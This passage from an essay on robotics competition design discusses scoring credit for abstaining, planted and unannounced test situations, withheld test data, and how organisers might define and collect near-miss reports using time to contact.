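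The 2025 Triage Challenge made it worthwhile to leave some doubtful answers blank by deducting points for wrong ones. Organisers could go further and give a credit *a* for a blank. If a right answer gains *g* points and a wrong one loses *l*, a team should answer only when its chance of being right is

$$p > \frac{l+a}{g+l}$$

For severe bleeding, where *g* was 4 and *l* was 2, it would take a credit of 2.2 points to make teams stay silent below 70% confidence, since (2 + 2.2)/6 = 0.7. But then a robot that never looked at anyone would get more than half of the available points.

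A better method would be to plant situations in which the robot should abstain, such as a locked door or a casualty whom no permitted sensor can assess. The organisers would give credit for stopping and reporting the problem only in those situations. This would take up course space and run time, and teams would soon train their robots to recognise locked doors, so the organisers would have to change the situations every year.

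#### Unannounced situations

The Robotics Challenge had a surprise task that changed between the two days, and the contest in Nancy drew its commands at random. Both had limits. The Nancy commands came from known lists of objects and places, and teams could ask for their preferred ones if they accepted a lower score. Teams in Nancy's industrial league had practised on the same task board beforehand, and referees worried that this had encouraged solutions that would not work elsewhere.

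Surprises make results harder to compare, because one team may draw an easier situation than another. RoCKIn later averaged scores over several runs under the same conditions, which rewards consistency, but Lima admits that this may not fully test how a robot adapts to the unexpected. A large pool of secret situations would let organisers test adaptation and still compare teams, if they could hold enough runs. *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (2023) describes withheld test data as a standard way to stop teams from tuning their entries to the test. Withholding data is easy in simulation, and BEHAVIOR already hides its starting positions, though not its tasks. With heavy robots on a real course, organisers would have to make sure that the safety staff knew about any surprises in advance.

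HuroCup, a humanoid contest that Anderson and colleagues helped to run, also discourages narrow preparation. In 2009 each robot had to enter eight events, including an obstacle run, basketball and weightlifting, and organizers added its scores together. A stronger arm for weightlifting could make the robot top-heavy in the other events. Teams knew every event in advance, so the format tests versatility more than judgment in a new situation.

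#### Near-miss reports

The published accounts of these eight events describe no system that required teams to report near misses. The closest example is the list Fletcher and colleagues compiled after the Urban Challenge, which included five close calls. Those close calls made it much easier to recognise that Talos repeatedly misjudged stopped and slow cars. Robinson and colleagues kept a similar record on a smaller scale by counting an emergency stop made before a fall as a safety event.

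Organisers would need a definition of a near miss that suited their event. The time left before contact, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, is more useful than distance alone, since racing cars constantly pass close to each other. A car 5 metres behind another and gaining at 1 metre per second has 5 seconds, while a robot running at 10 metres per second towards a person standing 5 metres away has half a second. Tracking cameras could flag such moments automatically, although they would be expensive on a large course.

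Teams would underreport near misses if reporting them lowered their scores or gave customers a reason to buy from someone else. Automatic detection would help with the scoring problem, and publishing combined figures for all teams before naming any of them might reduce the worry about losing customers. A person with access to the logs would still have to decide whether a robot had avoided a collision by good judgment or by luck.
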